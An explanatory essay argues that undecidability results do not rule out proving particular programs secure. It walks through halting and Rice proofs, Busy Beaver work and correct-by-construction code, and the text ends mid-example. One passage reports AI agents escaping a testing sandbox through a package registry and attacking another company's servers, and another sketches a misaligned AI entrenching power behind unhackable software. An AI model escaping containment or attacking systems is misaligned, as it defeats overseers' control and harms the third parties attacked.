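# Undecidability and provably secure software: what Rice's theorem and the halting problem do and do not forbid

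## The claim that secure software cannot be proved

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must and must not do. A popular argument against using it for security starts from two theorems. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop (the halting problem). Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this result to nearly any other question about what programs compute. Many people conclude that nobody can ever prove a piece of software secure. Some also conclude that every computer system must have a way in for attackers, however capable the AI that defends it.

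### Programs, flaws and proofs

A program is a finite list of instructions, and an input is anything it receives from outside, such as a typed word, a file or a network message. For example, a program might keep 100 public notices in a table in memory, in slots numbered 0 to 99. A visitor sends a whole number, and the program sends back the notice in that slot. The administrator's password is stored in memory just before the table.

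Suppose the programmer makes the program send back the contents of the numbered slot if the number is less than 100, and an error message otherwise. A tester tries 0, 57, 99, 100 and 4,000,000 and gets the right reply each time. Then somebody sends −1. Because −1 is less than 100, the program reads the place just before the first slot and sends back the password.

The missing check is a vulnerability, and the input −1, which an attacker can send to take advantage of it, is an exploit. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) defines a vulnerability broadly as any set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The policy here was implicit, since nobody had thought it necessary to write down that visitors must not see the password. Policies also differ between owners. Spring gives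 the example of a DNS server, a machine that looks up internet addresses. Answering queries from anyone in the world is correct if the server is open to the public, but a flaw if it should serve only a local network.

The repair is easy (check that the number is also at least 0), but more tests give only limited assurance that the repaired program has no other flaws. If the number arrives as 64 binary digits, there are about 18 quintillion possible inputs. One working exploit proves that a program is unsafe, but passed tests prove that it is safe only if they are known to cover every case, which never happens for real systems. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this asymmetry. In the title, $\Pi_1$ stands for claims about all cases and $\Sigma_1$ for claims that some case exists.

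An argument that covers every number at once does settle it. Such an argument needs a specification, a statement of what the program must and must not do that is precise enough for a proof to refer to. For the notice program, the specification might be that whatever whole number a visitor sends, the reply is either the contents of one of the slots 0 to 99 or the error message. To prove this for the repaired program, consider two cases. If the number is between 0 and 99, the program replies with the contents of that slot. Otherwise, it replies with the error message. The same proof fails for the original version at the point of the vulnerability, because "less than 100" does not imply "at least 0".

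Proofs about real programs are far longer than this, and people make mistakes in long proofs. So they write the proof in a formal language and run a proof checker, a small program that tests whether each step follows from the rules. "You're writing down a mathematical formula that describes the program's behavior," Bryan Parno, then at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine (2016), and the checker confirms that the formula is correct. Finding a proof can take years or fail, but checking a finished one always ends with a yes or a no.

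A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If a clerk puts a private letter into slot 17 by mistake, the program will send the letter to anybody who asks, and the proof will still be valid.

"Unhackable" also needs a careful definition. Here it means that no input an attacker can send through a system's modelled interfaces makes the system violate its specification. The modelled interfaces are the channels included in the mathematical description on which the proof rests, and an incident from July 2026 shows why the definition has to mention them. OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking exercises inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off. As Kang and Kim recount it, the agents escaped through the package registry, the only part of the sandbox connected to the internet. Some 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens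 of servers and collected login credentials. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the tests treated the registry only as a channel for fetching software packages, and an attacker could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the sandbox as its testers pictured it would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

A system that is unhackable in this sense can still be compromised by a bribed administrator or through a channel that nobody modelled. The claim is therefore weaker than the everyday meaning of "unhackable", but much stronger than "nobody has broken in yet", which is all that testing can show.

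### The inference

Written out, the argument against provable security has three steps:

1. Whether a program is secure depends on how it behaves when it runs.
2. Questions about how programs behave are undecidable, meaning that no one procedure always stops with the right answer for every program.
3. Therefore nobody can prove any program secure.

The premises are roughly right, but the conclusion does not follow. The fact that no one procedure works for every program does not imply that no program has a proof. The repaired notice program is a counterexample, at least for its one modest specification, since it has a three-sentence proof.

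People have been making this inference for a long time. In the subtitle of *Ruling over unruly programs*, a column for corporate security officers, Garfinkel (2003) promised to explain "why theoretical security is theoretically impossible". Garfinkel correctly reports that Turing's work rules out a program that could inspect "any given suspect program" and detect hostile code. Garfinkel then writes that programs digitally signed by publishers such as Microsoft and Adobe may contain exploitable bugs, and "It's theoretically impossible to prove that they don't." But these are particular programs, and their publishers could have written them in ways that made a proof easier. A reader, Kostadin Koruchev, made nearly the same objection underneath the column, writing that Turing's result is about an arbitrary program, but "nobody cares about arbitrary program" and people want to know about the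 ones that arrive in their e-mail.

Spring's paper makes a related but more scholarly argument. It starts from the same theorems and concludes that any modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities, so organisations should spend their money on fast patching and resilient systems instead of hunting for the last flaw. This advice is hard to fault for software written the way most companies write it, but the theorems do not support the claim for all possible software. The lack of a general method for listing flaws does not imply that there is always another flaw. The repaired notice program, for example, met its specification before anyone wrote down the proof. Even if step 3 were true, it would follow only that nobody could be certain which systems were not hackable, not that every system is hackable. Spring also notes in passing that verification is easier when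 people develop the software and its proof together, an option the three-step argument leaves out.

The distinction between every program and a particular program is already familiar, even in writing for general readers. Brookings' *Pentagon Looks to Fix “Pervasive Vulnerability” in Drones*, a popular article about a military research programme, correctly explains that a universal checker cannot exist, but that verifying that one particular program works as promised is extremely difficult but possible. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, adds that people routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code. Kang and Kim call the inference from undecidability to unprovable security "a misreading", yet people still make it, including some who know a lot about security.

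### An exchange on LessWrong

One of those people, who goes by the name elspood, began attacking and defending computer systems for a living in September 2000. In *Security Mindset*, elspood (2022) applies lessons from that career to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The post appeared on 21 June 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. One of its sections is titled "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible".

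Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that finding and patching flaws can go on forever, according to abramdemski's summary in *Security Mindset*, the forum's entry on the term. A secure system needs a positive argument that it is secure, resting on as few assumptions as possible, each very certain. A formal proof is about the purest example of such an argument.

The second half is wrong, and the text below the heading is milder than the heading. There elspood writes only that the halting problem "puts a certain standard of formalism outside our reach", and that engineers still have a duty to get the strongest assurance they can. Most of the evidence is practical. Development teams sometimes run 95% of their code in tests, but this takes enormous effort and still falls far short of formal assurance. After years of looking for ways to make whole classes of vulnerability impossible, elspood had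 found scalable ones for roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. Buffer overflows, for example (errors in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data), disappeared from web applications once developers lost direct access to the functions that manage memory. None of this shows whether proofs are possible in principle. If anything, the buffer overflow example suggests that they are, since restricting how people write programs made a certain flaw impossible.

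A commenter quoted the heading and replied, "This is really not true." The commenter argued that the halting problem rules out only a program that takes any piece of code and reliably classifies it as secure or insecure. It still allows an analyser with three possible answers: secure, insecure for a stated reason, and "I am uncertain", in which case the programmer has to improve the code. It also allows a system in which code comes with a machine-checkable proof of very strong security properties, for almost every program anyone would want to run in practice. The commenter called doing this "fiendishly difficult", said progress had been frustratingly slow, and added that a different result, Löb's theorem, does set real limits that matter for correctness proofs about AI.

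elspood answered that it would be nice to have the impossible thing, and then proposed a restatement. A high-confidence checker for an arbitrary specification is not possible, but it is probably possible, although very hard, to design systems that a program can check for the qualities that matter, provided someone can define those qualities formally. "Yes, I agree with this," the commenter wrote. (The restatement speaks of an arbitrary specification where the commenter had spoken of arbitrary code, and neither of them stopped over the difference.)

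They still disagreed about how practical this was. The commenter thought proven-secure software was considerably more tractable than many other parts of alignment, and expected it to arrive in any future in which aligned AI does. In the next reply, elspood gave up most of the claim in the heading. elspood maintained that some formal proofs really are impossible, but said that software with "many (or even all)" of the security properties people want could have formal guarantees, and that a path to many of these was already visible in 2022.

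Another commenter in the thread conceded having got "mostly nowhere" on how to prove software free of side channels, despite spending a fair amount of time on it after the discovery of the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Side channels leak secrets through, for example, the time a computation takes. The difficulty is real, but it comes from describing what information hardware leaks and has little to do with the halting problem or Rice's theorem.

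### An AI that nobody can hack

elspood also doubted that software security was on the critical path to human survival, "unless somehow it is a key defense against takeoff", takeoff being a rapid rise in the power of AI systems. There is a second exception, and it concerns what happens after some AI system, or a group that controls one, has already won.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask how long an institution that runs on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could stay in power. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They imagine a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, AI agents that stay loyal to its goals, and a drive to keep control for as long as possible. Their best guess is that no one on Earth could overthrow it for at least millions of years.

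Loyal AI systems would do every job the institution depends on, from commanding the military to producing energy, so a strike or a boycott would not hurt it. Opponents would have to take some harmful action, and the institution could afford to watch for that. At 2022 prices, hardware with probably at least the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. The authors expect the price to fall a long way, so the institution could afford one artificial guard per person, though they doubt it would need so many. Because the institution could keep copies of everything important all over the world, an attacker would have to cause destruction worldwide.

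Software is the weak point in this picture, because copies in many places protect against bombs and earthquakes but not against a flaw that all the copies share. When the paper considers how a rival might gather enough destructive power, it says, "Our main uncertainty here is about cybersecurity." Perhaps a hack could cause worldwide trouble in a very centralised world that it could not cause in a more decentralised one. The paper's remedy for deliberately designed computer viruses is for the institution to stop anyone from constructing them, which works only as long as nobody evades its policing.

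Unhackable software would be another kind of protection. Suppose an AI with bad aims takes power first and makes its systems unhackable, and somebody later builds an aligned AI that is far more capable. The aligned AI's greater intelligence would not help it find an exploit in the software, because there would be none to find. It would have to get in through something the proofs did not cover, such as the hardware or the people with access to it, which the institution can guard and watch. This would largely resolve the paper's main uncertainty in favour of whoever took power first.

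The same proofs would also work for an aligned defender. A hospital, a power grid or the sandbox around a company's AI agents could run software that no input breaks, however much attackers improved. If the three-step argument were sound, an entrenched AI could never be sure of its defences, but neither could anyone trying to keep such an AI from taking power.

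## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem forbid

Both theorems have short proofs that show where the three-step argument goes wrong. Each proof takes a supposed universal checker and constructs a program that this particular checker gets wrong.

### Why no program decides halting

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, as a virus scanner does. Suppose somebody has written a program H that takes the text of any program M and any input x and always stops. It outputs "yes" if M stops on x and "no" if M runs forever, and it is never wrong. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, a 2016 essay on the limits of verification, gives a shortened form of the proof that H cannot exist:

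1. Write a program G that contains H. When G receives the text of a program y, it uses H to find out whether y stops when y receives its own text as input.
2. If H outputs "no", G stops. If H outputs "yes", G enters an endless loop.
3. Run G on its own text. G now uses H to find out whether G stops on its own text.
4. If H outputs "yes", G loops forever, so H was wrong. If H outputs "no", G stops, so H was wrong again.

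G is built around H specifically to make H fail. Another checker may well be right about G, but it will fail on a different program built around it in the same way. The proof therefore shows that every checker fails on some program, but not that a single program defeats every checker, and the three-step argument would need at least that.

### From halting to security

Suppose a company sells a tool that decides memory safety, meaning that it correctly reports, for every program, whether the program can ever read or write outside the memory meant for its data. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that first simulates P on x, keeping all of P's data in a separate area so that nothing P does can reach any other memory. If the simulation finishes, Q writes one byte past the end of a buffer.

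Everything Q does before its last line is safe, so Q is unsafe exactly when P stops on x. Anyone with the tool could therefore solve the halting problem by writing Q and running the tool on it. Since no program solves the halting problem, the tool cannot work as described.

Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. It also works for leaking secrets, if the last line of Q sends out the administrator's password instead. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the general version, that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program ever reaches a given state.

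### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem carries out the reduction for a family of questions at once. For each input, a program either produces an output or runs forever. The function a program computes is the complete list of which output, if any, each input leads to. Two programs with different texts can compute the same function.

Rice's theorem states that if some programs compute functions with a given property and others do not, then no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property. For example, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its output is always the square of its input.

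The proof starts with a program that loops forever on every input. This program computes the empty function, which has no outputs. Suppose the empty function lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, since a procedure that decides one also decides the other.) Some program does have the property, so call it A. In the example, A could be a program that squares its input.

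Now take any program P and input x, and write a program T. Given an input y, T runs P on x and discards the result, then runs A on y and outputs the result. If P stops on x, T computes the same function as A and has the property. If P never stops on x, T never stops on any input, so it computes the empty function and lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property for every program could therefore be applied to T to decide whether P stops on x.

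The theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, not how the program computes it. *Rice's theorem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of whether a machine halts within five steps, which anyone can decide by running it for five steps.

Memory safety is not a property of the function either. Two versions of a program can give the same output for every input while one of them also overwrites a neighbouring byte that nothing ever uses. People who cite Rice's theorem to show that memory safety is undecidable are right about the conclusion, but they need the reduction with Q to prove it. The distinction matters because some questions outside the scope of Rice's theorem are easy to decide and useful for security. For example, if a language doesn't let programs rewrite themselves, a text search can determine whether a program contains any instruction for opening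 a network connection, and a program without such an instruction will never open a connection.

### One program at a time

The halting theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it halts. The three-step argument needs a different statement, roughly that no program can be proved secure, which does not follow. Similarly, if no key opens every lock, it does not follow that some lock has no key, let alone that no lock has one.

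Decidability is trivial for a single fixed program. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* contains a ten-line program that takes an even number greater than 2, looks for two primes that add up to it, and crashes if there are none. If its integers can be arbitrarily large, the program crashes on some input if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, has proved a weaker variant, in which each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors. The conjecture itself was still open on 21 September 2026, when 凤凰网 published *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*.

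Whether one particular program ever crashes is decidable, because either the procedure that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no" gives the right answer. The definition of "decidable" requires only that a correct procedure exists, even if nobody knows which one it is. So it makes no sense to call the security of one particular operating system undecidable. Its owners want to know whether anyone can prove that it is secure, and neither theorem addresses that question.

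*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI model, but that people can construct a set of models with proofs of alignment.

A reader of *radical intuitionistic rundumschlag*, a LessWrong post about logic and alignment, gave what they called the standard response to objections based on Rice's theorem, that people need to decide the question only for the programs they build. Rosko objects that this sidesteps the quantifier, because a guarantee about one program is still a guarantee about everything that could happen to it. In *The Undervalued Kleene Hierarchy*, Rosko also warns against confusing "for every x there is a suitable y" with the stronger claim that "there is one method that gives a suitable y for every x".

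The objection is correct that a quantifier remains after we choose a particular program, but it is "for every input" rather than "for every program". Mathematicians routinely prove statements of that kind. The proof about the repaired notice program, for example, covered every whole number in two cases. The finished program is already the one method, so the proof only has to show that it works.

The halting problem is a good example of the gap Rosko describes. Every program has a correct answer, "yes" or "no", but no single method finds the answer for every program. A single method does exist when every x has a suitable y and a procedure can check whether a given y is suitable for a given x. The method is to try every possible y in turn until one passes, though this may be very slow.

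The objection is strongest when nobody can define "suitable". *Radical intuitionistic rundumschlag* points out that anyone who restricts the situations an AI must handle then has to justify the claim that the restricted version still captures what people meant by alignment. This is a serious difficulty for alignment but a much smaller one for memory safety, where a model of the processor lists every state the machine can be in and the forbidden writes are easy to define. In either case, the difficulty comes from the lack of a specification and would remain even if halting were decidable.

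### True but unprovable

Gödel's completeness theorem does not guarantee a formal proof of every safety property that actually holds for a system, though Steve Omohundro, who wants formal proofs for all critical infrastructure, has argued that it does. The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. "This program never stops" is a statement about the ordinary whole numbers, which count the program's steps. The usual axioms also hold in structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and in one of those the program may stop after an infinitely large "number" of steps. In that case the completeness theorem does not supply a proof, even though the real program never stops.

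The halting theorem shows that such cases must exist. Suppose a machine can check proofs from some set of axioms, and the axioms never prove anything false about programs. If they also proved that a program runs forever whenever it does, the following procedure would decide whether a program P halts on input x. The procedure alternates between running P on x for one more step and checking whether the next string of symbols, in order of length, is a proof that P never stops on x. Eventually it either sees P stop or finds a proof that P runs forever. Since no procedure can decide halting for every program, some program runs forever without any proof of this from the axioms.

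When Q simulates that program as P, the simulation never ends, so the illegal write never happens and Q is memory-safe, but the axioms cannot prove it. If Q were unsafe, running it long enough would produce the illegal write, and the record of the run would be a proof. An existing flaw can therefore always be demonstrated, but a program may be free of flaws even when this cannot be proved. Kang and Kim build their analysis on this same asymmetry between exploits and tests.

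bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a program of this kind. Call it M. It lists the theorems of some trustworthy set of axioms, one after another, and stops if it ever finds the theorem "M never stops". If M stopped, the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So M runs forever, and for that very reason the theorem is not on the list.

The argument above can prove that M never stops, even though the axioms cannot, because it also assumes that the axioms are trustworthy, which they cannot prove themselves (a consequence of Gödel's second theorem). A statement is unprovable only relative to a set of axioms, so *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* goes too far when it concludes from similar programs that mathematics can never prove how they behave. Someone who adds the axiom that the old axioms are consistent can prove that a program searching the old axioms for a contradiction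 will never stop.

Researchers use Turing machines to measure how large a program must be before no proof in standard mathematics can settle what it does. A Turing machine is Turing's simplified model of a computer, in which a head moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table specifies what to write, which way to move, and which state comes next for each combination of state and symbol. The number of states measures the program's size because a machine with more states has a longer table.

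In May 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published a 7,910-state machine whose behaviour cannot be determined in standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states by August 2025. That record then fell four times in eleven days in October 2026. ChatGPT helped find two of the new machines, and Claude helped write machine-checkable proofs for three. The smallest now known, which Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October, has 215 states and therefore at most 430 rules. It lists all proofs in set theory and halts if one of them proves that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the machine will run forever, but set theory cannot prove that it will.

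A table of 430 rules is short, but these machines are highly unusual. People designed them to search for contradictions in mathematics, and made them as small as they could. They show that any size limit much above 200 states would still allow unprovable cases, but not that such cases are common among programs written to serve web pages or move a robot arm. A programmer who believes that a practical program like these is safe normally has a reason that could become a proof.

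### Every five-state machine

For some very small machines, people have settled every case. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states takes when started on a tape full of zeros. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether any n-state machine halts on that tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. So no procedure can compute S(n) for all n, although people can determine some individual values.

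The four-state value, 107, was known by 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. An online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof.

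There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. Many differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use, so the collaboration had to classify only 181,385,789. Machines that halt were easy to classify, since a modern computer can run 47 million steps almost instantly. For the others, contributors wrote deciders, programs that each recognise certain kinds of endless behaviour.

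Nearly all the deciders look for a set of configurations, where a configuration is the contents of the tape, the position of the head and the current state. The set must include the starting configuration and exclude any in which the machine halts, and every step from a configuration in the set must lead to another in the set. "The machine is in this set" is then an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step, so the machine can never halt. Proving this doesn't require knowing exactly what the machine does.

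None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, so these needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long in Coq, the proof assistant used to check the entire result. Readers who trust Coq need to read only the 121-line file that states the theorem and defines its terms.

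Blanchard and colleagues note that there is no "universal" decider, because the halting problem is undecidable. They still have a correct answer, with proof, for every machine in a class of trillions. This is consistent with undecidability because a list of the right answers is a decision procedure for any finite collection of programs. The halting theorem rules out only a single method that works for six states, seven states and every larger number.

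Six states may already be too many for us to determine which machines halt. According to BusyBeaverWiki, 608 six-state machines were still unresolved on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once. The best-known hard case, Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if it ever has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough probability estimate puts the chance of this below one in 10<sup>224,000,000</sup>. No one seriously expects Antihydra to halt, but there is still no proof that it runs forever.

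### Finite memory

Real computers have finite memory, and halting is decidable on a machine with finite memory. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that for his theoretical arguments it was essential "that the memory should be infinite".

A device whose entire changeable state, including its place in the program, fits into one kilobyte (8,192 bits) has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>2466</sup>. If nothing arrives from outside, each state determines the next, so a device that has taken more than 2<sup>8192</sup> steps must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Running the device for that long therefore decides whether it halts. If messages do arrive, each state has several possible successors, but one can still list every state the device could reach and check whether any violates the specification.

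The earlier proof fails here because a checker that keeps track of 2<sup>8192</sup> steps needs more memory than the device it checks. G contains the checker, so G does not fit on the device either and is not one of the programs the checker must classify correctly.

This refutes any claim that the security of software on a real computer is undecidable in principle, but it is almost useless as a method. A computer that performed 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> steps. Exhaustive checking works only for very small cases. For instance, the Goldbach program never crashes if its numbers have 32 binary digits, because people have checked the conjecture that far. In 2016, nobody yet knew whether this was also true for 64 digits.

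### What verification costs

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, also has discouraging results about verification. One concerns a version of the halting problem with a deadline, which asks whether program M stops on input x within n steps. Running M for n steps answers this. Suppose a checker could always answer in at most n − 2 steps. We could then write a new G that runs the checker on G's own code, stops at once if the answer is "no", and otherwise wastes n steps before stopping. As before, the checker would be wrong about G. (This ignores the time it takes one program to simulate another, which the full proof has to count.) *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* sums up the result as meaning that nobody can know what a program will do faster than by running it.

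That is true of a method that has to work for every program, but not of many individual programs. A program that counts down from 2<sup>100</sup> to zero and then stops would take longer than the age of the universe on any existing computer, yet anyone can see that it stops. The notice program's proof has two cases whether the visitor's number has 64 digits or a thousand, so the proof stays the same length even as the number of possible inputs grows enormously.

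A second result is about programs that use only a fixed number of true/false variables. Each additional variable doubles the number of possible states, so a few lines of code can describe a gigantic machine. In the worst case, checking the machine is hard even when the program is short. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof encodes arbitrary logical puzzles as programs, so a fast checker for all such programs would also solve all the puzzles quickly.

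The essay also reports a 2005 result that splitting a program into modules does not remove the difficulty in general, and it concludes that "Correctness doesn't decompose." It illustrates this with the Goldbach program. The part that tests whether a number is prime is easy to prove correct, but nobody knows whether the remaining three lines, which call it, can crash. Here again, "in general" means for every program that somebody could build from modules. Programmers can still choose modules whose specifications contain what the rest of the proof needs.

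The essay gives a good reason to think that this difficulty isn't confined to number theory. People know that the Goldbach program is hard only because they recognise the conjecture. If Goldbach had never written it down, the program would look like any other ten lines of code, so ordinary software may contain equally hard problems that nobody has recognised. There is also no computable limit on the length of the shortest proof for a program of a given size, even when the proof only has to show that a program which does stop will stop. A team that has searched for a proof for a year therefore cannot use a formula to decide whether to continue, though it can rewrite the code.

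### Four questions for an impossibility argument

A property can be undecidable for programs in general and still be provable for a particular program. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code* replied that a program consisting only of "return 0" provably halts. An argument that a particular program can't be verified is flawed if it would apply equally well to "return 0".

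The theorems allow an analyser that doesn't answer "yes" or "no" for every program. The commenter who answered elspood wanted one that may reply "I am uncertain", and the deciders in *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) can output UNKNOWN. The theorems also allow a sound checker for security, which never accepts a program that lacks the property but may reject some that have it. A checker that rejects everything is sound, so a sound checker's value depends on how many useful programs it accepts, and the theorems set no particular limit on that number. If the property is undecidable, any sound checker fails to accept some safe programs, but whenever somebody proves one of these safe, adding it to a list of exceptions makes the checker slightly better.

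If the builder may change the Goldbach program, they can replace the crash with an error message. The program is then safe whether or not the conjecture is true, so proving it safe requires no number theory.

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* denies that building programs to be correct gets around Rice's theorem. If it did, the essay argues, one person could write a program in Python, another could translate it into a language with stricter rules, and verification would be solved. This is a sound point about translators, which must accept any program and preserve its behaviour, including its flaws, but builders have more freedom. For example, a builder can take any program that outputs whole numbers and add a final stage that replaces the result with 2 unless it is prime. We can tell that the new program outputs only primes without analysing the original. Rice's theorem still holds,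 because recognising programs that end with this stage is much easier than recognising every program that outputs only primes. However, the new program gives a wrong answer wherever the right one was not prime. According to the essay, people who prove software correct write the program and the proof together, and often limit the program severely to make a proof possible.

**Is the obstacle computability or computing resources?** If no procedure can exist, faster computers and more capable AI make no difference. If a procedure exists but takes too much time or memory, they may help, and the argument needs an estimate for the kind of system in question instead of a worst case over all programs. For example, the five-state proof first took about 13 hours to check on an ordinary laptop. It took about 45 minutes after its contributors switched to a faster way of running Coq and divided the work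 among 13 processor cores.

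## How to write a program together with its proof

A developer who writes a program together with its proof can change the program when a step of the proof fails, then try again. Software is called correct by construction if its developers worked this way and changed or left out whatever they could not prove.

### The method

The work has five steps, though in practice builders go back and forth between them:

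1. Write the specification, including what the program may assume when it starts.
2. Choose how to store the data and what each loop will do.
3. For every loop, state an invariant, and find a whole number that gets smaller on each pass but never drops below zero.
4. Work out the proof obligations, which are the small statements that together imply the specification, and prove them.
5. If an obligation fails, change the code and return to step 4.

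Step 3 is needed because of loops. A program without loops has a limited number of paths, and a proof can cover them one at a time. A loop may run any number of times, so the proof needs a statement that stays true however often it runs. The shrinking number proves that the loop stops, because a whole number cannot keep shrinking without falling below zero.

Robert Floyd published the core of this method in 1967. He attached a statement to each point in a program's flowchart and proved that whenever one statement was true and the program moved to the next point, the statement there was true too. Two years later Tony Hoare turned the idea into logical rules for program text, one for each kind of instruction. His rule for loops is that if every pass preserves the invariant, then after the loop the invariant is still true and the loop's condition is false.

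Floyd and Hoare mostly wrote about existing programs. Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1968 that programmers should decide what the proof needs and write the program to fit. In the 1970s he added a way to calculate backwards from the desired result to the weakest starting condition that guarantees it. For example, if i ≤ 64 must be true after the instruction "add 1 to i", then i + 1 ≤ 64 must be true before it.

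A computer can do this calculation for every instruction. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe a tool that works backward through a machine-code program from the last instruction to the first, collecting the conditions. Once somebody has supplied the invariants, listing the obligations is automatic, and only proving them may take thought.

### Copying a packet into a buffer

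Suppose a server receives packets from the network. Each packet starts with a number n between 0 and 65,535, followed by some data. The sender chooses n. A routine has to copy the first n bytes of the data into a 64-byte buffer whose slots are numbered 0 to 63.

The specification says that the routine always stops, and that it writes only to those 64 slots and its own variables. It must either reject the packet or leave the first n bytes of the data in the first n slots. It also has to accept every complete packet that fits, since otherwise a routine that rejected everything would pass. Here is a first attempt:

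```
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = data[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The variable i counts the bytes copied so far, so a natural invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The third line writes to slot i, which creates an obligation to prove that i is between 0 and 63 whenever the program reaches that line. The builder knows that the invariant holds there and that i < n, because otherwise the loop would have ended. The obligation is therefore "if 0 ≤ i < n, then i ≤ 63".

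This is false for n = 65 and i = 64. With n = 65, the first 64 passes fill the buffer and the last one writes a byte just past its end. An attacker who sends n = 500 overwrites 436 bytes of whatever the server keeps there. The failed obligation has led the builder straight to the vulnerability, and it also shows how to repair it, because i < n guarantees i ≤ 63 only if n is at most 64. So the builder adds a check:

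```
if n > 64: reject the packet and stop
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = data[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The invariant is now 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 64, and the obligations are easy to prove:

1. When the loop starts, i is 0, n is not negative, and the check has made sure that n ≤ 64. So the invariant is true.
2. If the invariant is true and i < n, then i + 1 ≤ n, because both are whole numbers. So the invariant is still true after the pass.
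3. At the write, i < n and n ≤ 64, so i ≤ 63.
4. The quantity n − i is never negative, and each pass reduces it by 1. So the loop stops after n passes, which is at most 64.

To prove that the routine also copies the right bytes, the builder adds to the invariant the condition that slots 0 to i − 1 hold the first i bytes of the data. At the start there are no such slots, and each pass fills one more. When the loop ends, i is no longer less than n, and by the invariant it isn't greater than n either. So i = n, and the first n slots hold the first n bytes.

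Reading data[i] also creates an obligation to prove that byte i exists, which nothing so far guarantees. A packet's length field can be 64 when the packet contains only one byte of data, and then the routine also copies the next 63 bytes of the server's memory. If the server later sends the buffer back, the attacker receives them. Heartbleed, a flaw found in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014, worked in much the same way. The builder has to add a second check that rejects the packet if n is greater than the number of bytes that arrived.

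The second obligation in the list also relies on n staying the same during the loop. If the routine kept reading n from the packet, and the network card could still write to that memory, an attacker might change n after the check. So the routine should first copy n into its own variable, and the buffer must not overlap with that variable. Necula and Lee dealt with a similar problem by assuming, in their specification for small network programs, that a packet never overlaps with the memory the program may write to.

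### A loop that may never end

An obligation can also fail without the builder getting a counterexample. Suppose a server accepts any positive whole number of up to 1,000 digits. If the number is even, the server halves it, and if it is odd, the server multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. It repeats this until it reaches 1, then replies with the number of steps. For example, 5 leads to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the reply is 5. The specification requires the server to answer every request. If some number never led to 1, an attacker could send it and the server would never finish.

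The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number leads to 1. According to *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture* (Angeltveit, 2026), a computation has confirmed it for all numbers below 2<sup>71</sup>, but a proof seems out of reach with current techniques. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian), a computer-checked "disproof" from July 2026 exploited a bug in the proof checker. On 1 December 2026, theHigherGeometer still suggested Collatz as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is easy to explain.

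To prove that the loop ends, the builder of this server needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass. The number itself doesn't qualify because it can grow. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The number of steps left shrinks by 1 on each pass, but it exists for every starting number only if the Collatz conjecture is true.

The builder can avoid the problem by adding a step limit:

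```
k = 0
while x ≠ 1 and k < 100000:
    if x is even: x = x / 2
    otherwise: x = 3x + 1
    k = k + 1
if x = 1: reply with k
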